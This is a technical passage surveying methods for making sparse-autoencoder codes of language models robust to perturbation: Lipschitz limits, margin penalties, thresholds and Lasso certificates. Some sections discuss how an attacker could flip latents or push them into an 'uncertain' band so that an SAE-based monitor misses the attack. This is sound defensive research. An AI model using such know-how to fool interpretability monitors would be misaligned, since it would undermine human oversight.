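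Holding the decoder columns at length one, which is the usual way to keep rescaling from lowering the sparsity penalty, also works here. Brzozowski and Chung describe an alternative that leaves the column lengths free and multiplies each latent by the length of its column inside the penalty. The corresponding measure of sensitivity multiplies each encoder row by the length of its decoder column before computing σ₁, so rescaling cannot change the result. Older autoencoders often avoided the problem by using one matrix for both encoding and decoding. The autoencoder in *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012) decodes with the transpose of the encoder's matrix, so the encoder cannot shrink while the decoder grows.

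Near-duplicate latents can make the encoder's Lipschitz constant misleadingly low, even when the decoder columns have unit length. Splitting one latent into 100 weaker copies cuts its contribution to the constant to a tenth. Papers that report a low constant should therefore also report how similar the decoder columns are.

### Limiting the singular values

*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) compares seven ways of keeping a weight matrix's singular values small during training. The best known is spectral normalization, which estimates the largest singular value, σ₁, and divides the matrix by that estimate. The estimate comes from power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and its transpose. In an SAE, one iteration takes about as much compute as encoding two activations, which is negligible compared with a training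 batch of several thousand.

Dividing the whole matrix to lower one singular value lowers all the others too. Suppose E has singular values of 10, 2 and 1 and the limit is 5. Spectral normalization turns them into 5, 1 and 0.5, while the spectral capping that Newhouse and colleagues developed aims for 5, 2 and 1. In an SAE, a singular value of 10 could arise from 100 unit-length rows that all point the same way. Normalization would halve every row, including those of unrelated latents, whereas capping would shrink rows only along the shared direction.

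Parseval methods push all the singular values towards the same number. Moustapha Cisse and colleagues introduced them in 2017 with an update that replaces each singular value s by (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, a value of 1.5 falls to 1.31 and a value of 0.5 rises to 0.54. The target of 1 doesn't suit a wide SAE, for the reason given above. A penalty on ‖EᵀE − 8I‖² would suit the example with 4,096 latents and 512 dimensions better, since it is smallest when every singular value is about 2.8, which gives the rows an average squared length of one. Newhouse and colleagues note that equal singular values limit what the matrix can express. An encoder may work better if it responds more strongly in some directions than in others.

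They also attacked two small CIFAR-10 image classifiers, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. Both classified about 45% of clean images correctly, but the constrained network's accuracy fell more slowly as the attacker's budget grew. The constraint may not fully explain the difference, because the two networks also used different optimizers. The constrained network was also less confident in its correct answers from the start.

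The constraint reduced accuracy much more in transformers. A model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10 predicted 21.2% of next tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The bound is this large mostly because it is computed by combining the worst cases of every layer. In the model with that bound, the largest activation entry on a test batch was only 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained model.

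An SAE encoder is a single layer, so its own bound stays reasonably small. But a guarantee that starts from the language model's embeddings has to multiply the encoder's constant by those of all the layers before it. Bounding the encoder's constant at 3 therefore gives a useful guarantee when activations are perturbed, but practically no guarantee when the text is.

The closest experiment on language-model SAEs used plain weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added it to TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents for Pythia-70M. They held the dictionary's columns at length one, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder. With K = 40, the encoder row and dictionary column still pointed in roughly similar directions for 1,699 latents, compared with all 16,384 without the penalty.

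Jedryszek and Crook sampled 300 of the surviving latents, and 115 received no valid automatic explanation, compared with none of 300 from the ordinary SAE. The rest scored as well as ordinary latents. Adding the surviving latents' columns to the model's activations changed its text in the expected way 13.0% of the time, up from 6.3% with the ordinary SAE. SAEs trained with the penalty from different random seeds also agreed far more often. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller SAE without the penalty would do much the same. They ran no adversarial attack, and a TopK encoder has no finite Lipschitz constant however short its rows are. Still, the loss of nine in ten latents suggests that a careless limit on the encoder could eliminate most of an SAE's latents.

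### Penalizing the derivative

A limit on σ₁(E) treats all activations alike, including those that never occur. The contractive autoencoder reduces sensitivity only around the training data. In *Learning invariant features through local space contraction*, Rifai, Muller and colleagues (2011) add a penalty to the reconstruction loss. The penalty is the sum of the squared derivatives of every latent with respect to every input, or ‖J(x)‖²_F, the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian J. The encoder must stay sensitive to the directions in which the data vary in order to reconstruct them, so the penalty mostly reduces its sensitivity to other directions. Rifai and colleagues found that the resulting features followed the data's main local variations and were more invariant to most other changes.

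The penalty's effect depends on the activation function. With a linear encoder, it is weight decay, as *A practical tutorial on autoencoders for nonlinear feature fusion* (2018) points out. With a sigmoid, whose output h ranges from 0 to 1, *Reconstruction of Hidden Representation for Robust Feature Extraction* (2017) gives each latent's contribution as (h(1 − h))² times the squared length of its row in the encoder weight matrix. Pushing h close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat, lowers this contribution without changing the weights.

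An SAE with ReLU offers no such flat region for active latents. The derivative of an active latent is its encoder row, and that of an inactive latent is zero, so

‖J(x)‖²_F = Σ ‖eᵢ‖², summed over the active latents

If all rows have length one, this is the number of active latents, so penalizing it adds nothing to the SAE's existing control of L0. Otherwise, the penalty acts as weight decay on each row, in proportion to how often its latent is active. A latent active on 10% of inputs is penalized 100 times as much as one active on 0.1% whose row has the same length. The penalty would therefore give the least protection to rare latents, which were the least stable under paraphrase in the experiment by Huang and colleagues.

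The penalty also measures average sensitivity rather than the worst case. For 64 active latents with rows of length one, the Frobenius norm is 8 whether the rows are orthogonal or identical, but σ₁ is 1 if they are orthogonal and 8 if they are identical. An attacker gains much more when the rows are identical, even though the penalty is the same. The penalty doesn't capture the jumps in TopK and JumpReLU either, because a derivative describes only the slope between jumps.

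*Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also penalizes a Jacobian during SAE training, but to make the computation between latents sparse rather than to make the encoder robust. The penalty concentrated the Jacobian's magnitude in fewer entries and made the entries only slightly smaller overall.

### The adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues use their squared penalty to smooth the optimal code because a one-layer encoder can follow abrupt changes only with very large weights. Their adaptive elastic net SAE minimizes the average of

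½‖x − (Dz + c)‖² + λ₁ Σ wᵢ|zᵢ| + λ₂‖z‖²

The first two terms are those of the Lasso, except that each latent has its own weight wᵢ. The third is the squared penalty.

The method adapts the weights during training by keeping a running average of each latent's activity and comparing it with a reference, the mean over the most active 5% of latents. The weight is the reference divided by the latent's own average, raised to the power γ and kept between 0.01 and 10. With γ = 0.5, a latent with a hundredth of the reference activity gets a weight of 10, while one with four times the reference gets 0.5. This is meant to avoid the shrinkage that a uniform penalty causes in established latents and to suppress spurious ones. All weights are 1 for the first 4,000 steps, so that latents with low activity at the start aren't suppressed before they become useful.

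The stability theorem holds the dictionary and the weights fixed. Let z and z′ be the optimal codes for x and x′, and write Δz and Δx for the differences. At the optimum the slopes of all the terms balance, so

Dᵀ(Dz − x) + 2λ₂z + λ₁s = 0

where s is a slope (formally, a subgradient) of the weighted absolute values, including the rule that latents cannot be negative. The same equation holds for z′ with a slope s′. Subtract one from the other and take the dot product with Δz. Because the penalty is convex, its slope never decreases as z grows, so (s − s′)·Δz is at least zero and can be dropped. This leaves

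‖DΔz‖² + 2λ₂‖Δz‖² ≤ Δx·DΔz ≤ ‖Δx‖ ‖DΔz‖

Call ‖DΔz‖ t. Then 2λ₂‖Δz‖² is at most ‖Δx‖t − t², which is largest at t = ‖Δx‖/2, where it equals ‖Δx‖²/4. Hence

‖Δz‖ ≤ ‖Δx‖ / (2√(2λ₂))

The same inequality gives t² ≤ ‖Δx‖t, so the reconstruction from an optimal code never moves further than the activation, even for the plain Lasso, which has no squared penalty. Any instability in Lasso codes is therefore in how they divide the reconstruction among latents.

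For the Llama experiments, Chaudhry and colleagues set λ₂ to 0.0001, which gives a constant of about 35. If an attacker moves the activation by 10% of its length, the theorem guarantees only that the code moves by no more than about 3.5 times the activation's length. With a well-spread dictionary, an accurate code is only about as long as the activation, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any change that matters. Lowering the constant to 1 would require λ₂ = 0.125.

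The pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99 shows what each setting does. Suppose the activation equals the first column and λ₁ is zero. With λ₂ = 0.0001, the optimal code is (0.99, 0.01), and changing the activation to the second column moves the code 9.8 times as far as the activation. The factor would be 10 without any squared penalty, so the penalty barely helps. At this setting, the penalty begins to matter only when the similarity is well above 0.99. With λ₂ = 0.125, the factor drops to 0.4, but the code becomes (0.46, 0.42), which makes it hard to tell which of the two concepts is present. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge that when λ₂ is too large, codes become dense and their latents lose their separate meanings.

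The theorem also concerns the optimal code, which the trained encoder only approximates. That encoder uses ReLU, so it has a finite Lipschitz constant, and a few power iterations would give an upper bound on it. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training naturally keeps the encoder's weights moderate, but they report no measured value and no attacks in the main text or appendices.

### What the elastic net cost

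Chaudhry and colleagues compared their elastic net SAE with TopK, using 4,096 latents on Pythia 70M and 131,072 on Llama 3.1 8B. Each cell of the table gives the TopK result first and the elastic net result second. Typical coherence is the 90th percentile of the columns' similarity to their nearest neighbours, and maximum coherence is the similarity between the two most similar columns.

| Model and L0 | Explained variance | Dead latents | Typical coherence | Maximum coherence |
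|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, about 16 | 0.680 / 0.632 | 2.3% / 6.6% | 0.326 / 0.685 | 0.986 / 0.936 |
| Pythia, about 32 | 0.760 / 0.719 | 13.9% / 1.3% | 0.329 / 0.628 | 0.989 / 0.963 |
| Pythia, about 128 | 0.904 / 0.854 | 12.0% / 3.1% | not given | not given |
| Llama, about 32 | 0.505 / 0.199 | 88.0% / 55.4% | 0.313 / 0.143 | 1.000 / 0.585 |
| Llama, about 64 | 0.580 / 0.400 | 80.2% / 45.0% | 0.360 / 0.182 | 1.000 / 0.862 |
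| Llama, about 128 | 0.656 / 0.469 | 80.3% / 39.3% | 0.438 / 0.218 | 1.000 / 0.989 |

The loss of explained variance is four to five percentage points on Pythia but severe on Llama, where the elastic net with about 126 active latents reconstructs activations less well than TopK does with 32. An SAE that explains only a fifth of the variance describes little of the model, even if its codes are stable.

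The gap on Llama probably comes from the adaptive weights rather than the squared penalty. The adaptive weights apply up to ten times the base penalty to the least active latents, while the squared penalty, at λ₂ = 0.0001, shrinks a latent that is active alone by only 0.02%. So the gap shouldn't count as a tradeoff for stability. A squared penalty this small also can't have made the optimal codes much more stable, except where columns nearly coincide. It does seem to help training, since the version with adaptive weights and no squared penalty often collapsed.

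Shrinkage also remained. On Pythia at an L0 of about 128, the reconstruction kept 87.6% of the activations' summed absolute values, compared with 95.4% for TopK. Chaudhry and colleagues prove that adaptive weights eliminate the shrinkage due to λ₁, but only in an idealized limit where the weights of spurious latents grow without bound.

The clearest gain is in dead latents, though the comparison favours the elastic net. TopK SAEs normally train with an auxiliary loss that revives dead latents, which Chaudhry and colleagues left out to compare the methods at equal compute. Activity was also spread more evenly across the live latents. On Pythia at the highest L0, the most active tenth accounted for 48% of all activity, down from 86%. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute this to the weights, which they say penalize frequently active latents more, but their formula penalizes them less.

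The coherence figures matter most for robustness, and they are mixed. The most similar pair of columns is always less similar than under TopK. The improvement is large on Llama at the lowest L0, where the similarity is 0.585. At that similarity, an encoder needs to amplify differences by a factor of only 1.6 to tell two concepts apart, whereas it cannot tell identical columns apart at all. On Pythia, however, typical coherence about doubled. The paper marks higher values of this measure as better for Pythia and lower values as better for Llama, but higher values help an attacker because more concepts then have a close neighbour to swap with.

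This pattern could arise because the squared penalty tends to activate overlapping latents together. The penalty is λ₂ for one latent at 1, but only half that in total for two identical latents at ½. An elastic net without adaptive weights showed this tendency much more strongly on Pythia, with more than 200 active latents per input and sets of active columns that nearly cancelled one another.

The method also won on reconstruction, but only in a synthetic test. Chaudhry and colleagues built 1,024 columns that all leaned strongly towards one shared direction and activated 16 at a time. At an L0 of about 32, the elastic net explained 0.665 of the variance with 41% of its latents dead, while TopK explained 0.547 with 96.5% dead.

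It is unknown whether people can make sense of the elastic net's latents. Chaudhry and colleagues leave a comprehensive assessment of interpretability to future work. That assessment would need to examine cases where several nearly identical latents share a concept.

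## Margins between active and inactive latents

In TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, a small change to the input can make a latent's activation jump unless the latent is far enough from the boundary between active and inactive. The distance to this boundary, called the margin, is easy to compute but harder to increase, because an SAE has thousands of latents and some of them will be close to their boundaries on almost any input.

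### The smallest change that flips a latent

Latent i has the score sᵢ = eᵢ·x + bᵢ, where eᵢ is its encoder row, and it is active if the score exceeds a threshold θᵢ. For ReLU the threshold is zero, whereas JumpReLU SAEs such as those in *Gemma Scope* (2024) learn one for each latent. A perturbation δ changes the score by eᵢ·δ, which is at most ‖eᵢ‖‖δ‖ in size. To reach the threshold, δ must therefore have a length of at least

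|sᵢ − θᵢ| / ‖eᵢ‖

and a push straight along eᵢ needs no more than that. With a score of 1.30, a threshold of 1.25 and a row of length one, the flip distance is 0.05. Doubling the row, the bias and the threshold would double the difference in scores but leave the flip distance at 0.05, so raw score differences are a poor way to compare two SAEs.

A TopK latent has no fixed threshold and switches off when an inactive latent overtakes it. The perturbation changes the difference between their scores by (eᵢ − eⱼ)·δ, so the flip distance is

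(sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖

Suppose the k-th highest score is 2.10, the next is 2.04, and the two rows have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.5. Then ‖eᵢ − eⱼ‖ = √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = 1, and the flip distance is 0.06. If the rows were orthogonal, it would be 0.042, because a perturbation of the same size could change the difference between the scores more. The latents on either side of the cutoff have the smallest difference in scores, but another pair can have a smaller flip distance if its rows point further apart. Finding the smallest flip distance exactly requires checking every pair of an active and an inactive latent. For 64 active latents out of 4,096, that is about 258,000 pairs, which a computer can check quickly. If a ReLU follows the selection, a selected latent also switches off when its score falls to zero.

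Flip distances could put a lower bound on how far the activations moved in the one-token attacks by Li and colleagues. If an edit switches off a latent whose flip distance was 1.75, the activation moved by at least 1.75.

The robustness of a monitor that uses one latent depends only on that latent's margin. Keeping the whole set of active latents fixed is much harder, because a single flip changes the set. If each of 4,096 latents independently has a 0.1% chance of being close enough to its threshold for an attacker to flip it, the attacker can flip any of about four latents on an average input, and only 1.7% of inputs have none that can be flipped.

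Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the gap between the lowest active score and the highest inactive score in a TopK SAE for a one-layer language model, with 256 of 2,048 latents active. The median gap was 0.0001, and 99% of gaps were below about 0.0006. They also trained SAEs with random noise added to the scores before selection. At the lowest noise level, a standard deviation of 0.05, they encoded each token twice and divided the number of latents active both times by the number active at least once. This overlap was 29% for TopK and 71% for JumpReLU, compared with 7% expected by chance. TopK does worse because noise in any other latent's score can displace an active latent.

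The SAEs trained with independent noise on every score could have reduced their loss by learning scores that lie further from the cutoff than the noise reaches. They evidently did not, and explained variance fell from 0.90 to 0.75 for TopK and from 0.92 to 0.78 for JumpReLU. Training with noise is therefore not enough to produce wide margins, at least in this small model. However, this noise differs from an attack on the activation, because changing the activation's 512 numbers cannot move 2,048 scores independently.

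### Margins predict which latents survive a paraphrase

Huang and colleagues tested, again without an attacker, whether margins predict which latents switch off. They divided the active latents of a TopK SAE for GPT-2 into eight equal groups by how far their scores lay above the cutoff. Paraphrasing the input switched off 94% of the latents in the group closest to the cutoff and 0.6% in the farthest group. In a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope, it switched off 62% of the latents in the tenth closest to their thresholds and 1.5% in the farthest tenth. They did not divide the margins by the lengths of the encoder rows, though doing so might have made the predictions more accurate.

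They also found that activating fewer latents makes the boundary less crowded. With K = 128, 54% of texts had a score difference below 0.01 at the cutoff, compared with 10% with K = 32. Dictionary size had almost no effect. A larger K probably crowds the boundary because an SAE has few latents with very high scores and many with middling ones, so a cutoff further down the ranking falls where scores are dense. Averaged over three dictionary sizes, rare latents survived a paraphrase 65% of the time with K = 32 and 50% with K = 128. However, reconstruction was worse with the smaller K. In the largest dictionary, the squared error was 1.35 with K = 32 and 0.89 with K = 128.

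### Penalizing scores near the boundary

To reduce this crowding, Huang and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes apart the scores on either side of the TopK cutoff. It raised the average difference from 0.024 to 0.060 and halved the share of texts with a difference below 0.01. But the squared error rose from 0.88 to 3.58, and the share of latents that ever activate fell from 97% to 73%. The survival rate of rare latents under paraphrase also fell, from 58% to 43% in the main comparison and from 45% to 42% in an appendix.

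The penalty may have failed at its purpose because its target difference was only 0.01, while paraphrases switched off 94% of the latents with margins of up to 0.156. Such a small gap could hardly protect any latents, and a larger one would probably harm reconstruction even more. A related penalty, which applies only when the difference is below the target, did not noticeably change the crowding or the reconstruction.

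A different loss worked better. It trains the encoder to score the latents active on a text above the competing latents just below the cutoff when it encodes a paraphrase of that text. Latents were still as crowded around the cutoff as before, but the survival rate of rare latents rose from 47% to 56% on texts that Huang and colleagues had not used for tuning. Squared error rose only from 0.880 to 0.888. The gain in survival rate was smaller for a Qwen model (1.7 percentage points) and absent for Gemma 2 9B.

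Part of the gain may come from latents that have become easier to activate. In a separate check, the share of rare latents that stayed active on the correct paraphrase rose by 6.5 percentage points, but the share active on a paraphrase of an unrelated text also rose, by 5.5 points. An adversarial version of this loss would replace the paraphrase with an attacked activation. This version appears to be untested and would need the same check.

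There is also no published test of a margin penalty for JumpReLU. It could add a cost whenever a latent's flip distance is below a target r:

max(0, r − |sᵢ − θᵢ| / ‖eᵢ‖)

Dividing by ‖eᵢ‖ prevents the encoder from satisfying the penalty by making its rows longer. The penalty pushes scores just above the threshold up and those just below it down, so L0 could rise or fall. Either way, the encoder would have to exaggerate some weak concepts and suppress the rest. This would make reconstruction worse, because the latents' values would no longer match the concepts' strengths.

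The penalty could also interfere with learning the thresholds. Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain that a JumpReLU threshold receives a training signal only from scores within a small window around it. A successful penalty would empty that window. Their gated SAE uses one score to decide whether a latent is active and another to set its value, and it applies the sparsity penalty only to the first. Applying a margin penalty in the same way could partly avoid distorting the values. The penalty would still influence both scores, because their encoder rows differ only in length.

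### Raising the thresholds

Raising a threshold from 1.25 to 1.50 turns off a latent with a score of 1.30 and increases its flip distance from 0.05 to 0.20. It also moves the threshold closer to stronger activations, reducing the flip distance of a latent with a score of 1.52 from 0.27 to 0.02.

The margins that Huang and colleagues report for the Gemma Scope SAE allow a rough estimate of the net effect. Raising every threshold by 1 would switch off nearly two-fifths of the active latents, reducing L0 by the same proportion. The number of latents just above their thresholds would fall to slightly more than half of what it was, which is a modest gain for a large loss of weak concepts. Reconstruction error would also rise, by roughly the sum of the lost latents' squared values if no other latents took over their contributions. Each latent that still flipped would cause a larger jump. Researchers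 routinely train SAEs with different L0s, but apparently nobody has measured flip distances across them under attack.

### Separate thresholds for switching on and off

Thermostats avoid constant switching by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one. A latent could likewise switch on above 1.35, switch off below 1.15 and keep its previous state in between. A latent that has just switched on would have a flip distance of 0.20 instead of nearly zero.

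This design needs a previous state, but an SAE encodes each activation independently. The state could come from the preceding token or from an earlier layer. Bolik and colleagues found some reason to try an earlier layer. In the middle layers of the model they studied, about 60% of the latents that an adjective switched off had been active at an earlier layer. But with any memory, identical activations can receive different codes, and an attacker who switches a latent on early in a text may keep it on long after the cue has gone. Lingering latents would also raise L0, though keeping weak ones active might slightly improve reconstruction. The SAE would not record concepts that never exceed the upper threshold.

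No published SAE seems to work this way. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) and *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) do give each latent two thresholds, but they use one for positive scores and one for negative scores, so that a latent can also represent the opposite of its concept. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* reports that at one location in a language model, training became unstable within a few steps of when threshold training began. Additional thresholds may therefore be difficult to train.

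### An "uncertain" band

The remaining option is to keep the encoder as it is and change how its output is reported. If a latent's score is within r‖eᵢ‖ of its threshold, the SAE marks the latent as uncertain. An attacker with budget r can then push a latent from "on" to "uncertain", but needs more than 2r to push it from "on" to "off". Reconstruction and L0 stay the same if the decoder still uses the original values. The drawback is that many latents are marked uncertain, especially those for weak concepts, so the user can't tell whether they are on or off.

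This appears to be untested for SAEs, but the JumpReLU results of Huang and colleagues are detailed enough to calculate the effect a band would have had under paraphrase. The table covers only latents active on the original text and gives the band in units of score.

| Width of band above the threshold | Active latents marked uncertain | Share of all losses inside the band | Loss rate outside the band |
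|---|---|---|---|
| No band | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| 0.20 | 10% | 26% | 20% |
| 0.55 | 25% | 56% | 14% |
| 1.41 | 50% | 85% | 7% |
| 3.13 | 75% | 97% | 3% |

Marking half of the active latents as uncertain would have covered 85% of the losses. That many uncertain latents may be acceptable for an audit that can follow up on them, but less so for an automatic monitor. An attacker could also deliberately push latents into the uncertain range. A monitor would miss this attack if it treated uncertain latents as off, but treating them as on would raise many false alarms.

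### The encoder gap

The Lasso code has a margin of its own, which Sulam and colleagues used to prove a robustness guarantee. Let r = x − Dz be the residual, the part of the activation that the code leaves unexplained. Raising latent i by a tiny amount t reduces the error term by t(dᵢ·r) and adds λt to the penalty. At the optimum no such change can pay off, which gives two conditions:

|dᵢ·r| = λ if latent i is active

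|dᵢ·r| ≤ λ if latent i is inactive

The slack λ − |dᵢ·r| measures how far an inactive latent is from becoming active, and it is zero for active latents. The encoder gap τₛ is the (s + 1)-th smallest slack across all latents. If the code has k active latents, τₛ is zero for every s below k. Raising s above k excludes the inactive latents closest to becoming active, which makes the gap larger.

The lemma states that if τₛ > 2ν, no perturbation of length up to ν can move the code by more than

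ν / √(1 − η)

where η is the restricted isometry constant for s columns. The proof starts from a fact derived earlier for the elastic net, that the reconstruction from an optimal code never moves further than the activation. The residual is the activation minus the reconstruction, and since each moves by at most ν, the residual moves by at most 2ν. Each dot product dᵢ·r therefore changes by at most 2ν, and any latent with more slack than that stays off. The codes before and after the attack thus use only the remaining s latents. On so few columns, decoding can shrink the difference between the codes by no more than a factor of √(1 − η). The decoded difference is at most ν long, which gives the bound.

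The factor of 2 in the condition is unnecessary. If v is the perturbation and DΔz is the change in the reconstruction, the inequality ‖DΔz‖² ≤ v·DΔz from the same proof implies that ‖v − DΔz‖² ≤ ν² − ‖DΔz‖². The residual therefore changes by at most ν, so a gap above ν is enough.

For the earlier pair of columns with cosine similarity 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the inactive latent has a slack of 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001. The original lemma guarantees that it stays off for perturbations shorter than 0.0005, and the sharper condition extends this to 0.001. The smallest perturbation that turns it on has length about 0.007, so both bounds are conservative.

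### A certificate for classifiers

Sulam and colleagues used the lemma to certify a linear classifier that reads the code. Let ρ be the lead of the winning class over the runner-up, and c the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. If the code moves by at most ν/√(1 − η), the lead shrinks by at most c times as much. The predicted class therefore cannot change as long as

ν ≤ min( τₛ/2, ρ√(1 − η)/c )

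With τₛ = 0.2, ρ = 0.5, c = 2 and η = 0.36, the limits are 0.1 and 0.2, so the certified radius is the smaller one, 0.1. One can compute the radius for every s and keep the largest. Because η is infeasible to compute for a large dictionary, Sulam and colleagues replaced it with an upper bound, the largest sum of absolute cosines between one column and s − 1 others.

They attacked a classifier on artificial data built from a dictionary of 120 columns in 100 dimensions, with a coherence of 0.054. Gradient-based attacks within the certified radius changed no labels, as the theorem requires. They then trained dictionaries of 256 columns on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and computed certificates for 200 test images. They measured certified accuracy, the share of images that the model classifies correctly and has a certificate for at a given radius.

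The comparison was with randomized smoothing, a standard method that works for any classifier. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) explains that the method adds Gaussian noise to copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If a share p of the copies get the same class and the noise has standard deviation σ, no perturbation shorter than the radius σΦ⁻¹(p) can change the returned class, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and 99% agreement, the radius is 0.58. More noise permits larger radii but lowers accuracy.

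The two methods had similar certified accuracy. Smoothing required many noisy copies of each image to keep the chance of a false certificate at 0.01%. It also required a different smoothed classifier for each noise level. The sparse-coding certificate was deterministic and took almost no computation. The comparison covers only small dictionaries and simple images, and it concerns the digit's label, not the stability of individual latents.

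### The price of a larger λ

Each slack is at most λ, so the certified radius is at most λ/2. The two MNIST models used λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limit the radius to 0.10 and 0.15 for inputs of length at most one. The model with the larger λ reached larger radii.

For an SAE, a λ large enough for a useful radius would discard much of the code. Suppose an activation of length one consists of 64 concepts with orthogonal columns, each with a strength of 0.125. A certified radius of 0.1 requires a λ of at least 0.2. This exceeds every concept's strength, so the Lasso returns a code of zeros. The sharper condition permits λ = 0.1, but each latent then shrinks from 0.125 to 0.025, and the reconstruction misses 64% of the activation's squared length. Some concepts in real activations are stronger and would survive, but the weak ones would disappear first.

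### Smoothing the latents themselves

Randomized smoothing could in principle certify whether each of an SAE's latents is active, but for ReLU and JumpReLU it would take thousands of encodings to estimate the flip distance, which a single division gives exactly. Adding noise with standard deviation σ to the activation gives the score a standard deviation of σ‖eᵢ‖, so an active latent stays on in a share p = Φ((sᵢ − θᵢ)/(σ‖eᵢ‖)) of the noisy copies. Inserting this p into the formula for the radius gives (sᵢ − θᵢ)/‖eᵢ‖, which is the flip distance.

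Smoothing is more promising for text, because the noisy copies also pass through the language model's layers. *CluCERT* (2025) smooths text classifiers by masking random words, filling the gaps with similar ones and taking a vote. For an SAE, each noisy copy would need its own pass through the language model. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025) find in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples suffice with little loss, which makes this less daunting. But a latent for negation may depend on the single word "not", and if the masking often removes that word, the vote will switch the latent off. No published work seems to have applied smoothing to SAE latents. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) offers a certification framework for SAEs, but it certifies the language model's expected error, not the stability of codes.

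### Near-duplicate columns

The guarantee of Sulam and colleagues fails for dictionaries with nearly identical columns, such as those of the TopK SAEs that Chaudhry and colleagues trained on Llama. Suppose an active latent has an exact duplicate that is inactive. Both columns have the same dot product with the residual, so the duplicate's slack is zero. If the duplicate is not among the s latents that may activate, the encoder gap is zero and the lemma does not apply. If it is among them, η is 1 and the bound on how far the code can move is infinite.

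Even without duplicates, a dictionary of 4,096 columns in 512 dimensions would be too crowded for the version that one can compute. A column's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least 7 on average. If a column reaches this average, its 63 largest absolute cosines add up to more than 1, so the upper bound on η always exceeds 1 for 64 active latents. The MNIST dictionaries avoided this problem because they had only 256 columns in 784 pixel dimensions. Sulam and colleagues could even add a training penalty that pushes all columns towards right angles with each other, an arrangement that is impossible when columns outnumber dimensions.

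Certifying one activation at a time can fix part of this problem. The proof uses η only for the s columns that may be active, and for a given activation those columns are known. Their smallest singular value is easy to compute and can replace √(1 − η). For 64 random columns in 512 dimensions it is typically about 0.65, so the code would move by at most about 1.5ν. There would still be no useful guarantee for activations that use a latent with a near-duplicate, but there might be one for others. Merging near-duplicate columns first would help further. No published work tests either step on a language model's SAE.

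The lemma also applies only to exact Lasso codes. Sulam and colleagues used an approximate solver during training but computed the exact solution afterwards, because the encoder gap is meaningless for approximate codes. The lemma therefore doesn't cover an ordinary SAE's predicted codes, however good the dictionary is. For a JumpReLU encoder, the flip distances provide a certificate instead. If ν is smaller than every latent's flip distance, the support cannot change, and the code moves by at most σ₁(E_S)ν, where E_S contains the encoder rows of the active latents. This holds even if the dictionary contains duplicates. With thousands of latents, the smallest flip distance will usually be tiny, so the certificate is most useful for a monitor that relies on only a few strongly active latents.

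## Solving for the sparse code instead of predicting it

Anyone with an SAE's dictionary can compute the exact Lasso codes that the encoder-gap guarantee requires by running an optimization algorithm on each activation. These codes should also be more accurate than an encoder's predictions, because an encoder scores each latent separately, so an active concept can activate the latents of neighbouring concepts.

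### Interference between latents

Suppose activations are two-dimensional and the dictionary has three unit-length columns, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.71, 0.71), with d₃ halfway between the other two. If only the third concept is present, at strength 1, then x = d₃. An encoder whose rows are the dictionary's columns and whose biases are −0.2 returns the code (0.51, 0.51, 0.80). All three latents are active, and the reconstruction (1.07, 1.07) is about 50% larger than the activation.

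The Lasso code with λ = 0.2 is (0, 0, 0.8). With the third latent at 0.8, the unexplained part of the activation has length 0.2, and its dot product with d₁ is 0.14. This is less than λ, so the first latent stays off, and by symmetry so does the second. As with the earlier pair of near-duplicate columns, when we solve for the code, whether a latent turns on depends on what the other latents leave unexplained.

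Training can find better encoder rows than the columns themselves. The row (1, −1) gives the first latent a score of 1 for d₁, −1 for d₂ and 0 for d₃, which is right, and (−1, 1) does the same for the second latent. But no row works for the third latent without a bias, because the score must be zero or negative for both d₁ and d₂. Since d₃ is proportional to their sum, the score for d₃ would also be zero or negative. A negative bias solves the problem only at one strength. With the row (2.41, 2.41) and a bias of −2.41, the third latent is 1 for d₃ and 0 for d₁ and d₂, but it rises to 2.41 if the first concept occurs at strength 2.

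In a wide SAE, interference is the sum of many small overlaps. Suppose 64 of 4,096 concepts are present at strength 1, and the columns point in random directions in 512 dimensions. The interference on each latent then has a standard deviation of about √(64/512) = 0.35. If the encoder's rows equal the columns, about nine inactive latents score above 1 and half of the active ones score below 1, so no threshold separates the two groups. Barin-Pacela and colleagues add that an encoder's errors are largest when concepts are correlated or form a hierarchy, as concepts in real networks often do.

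### The amortization gap theorem

*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt) proves that no encoder consisting of a linear map followed by a ReLU can recover every sparse code. The result applies to n latents, activations with d < n dimensions, and all codes with at most K active latents, where K is at least 2. It assumes the restricted isometry property and K log(n/K) ≤ d, so that each activation determines its code in principle.

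The proof compares inputs that contain one concept with inputs that contain two. Ignoring biases, let G = ED, so that Gᵢⱼ is the score that concept j, at strength 1, gives to latent i. If concept i is present alone, latent i must be 1, so Gᵢᵢ = 1. If concepts i and j are both present, latent i must still be 1, so Gᵢᵢ + Gᵢⱼ = 1 and Gᵢⱼ = 0. Since this holds for every pair, G is the identity matrix, which has rank n. But G is the product of an n × d matrix and a d × n matrix, so its rank is at most d, which is a contradiction because d < n. Adding biases doesn't avoid the contradiction if concepts occur at several strengths, because latent i must match all of them, which forces its bias to be zero.

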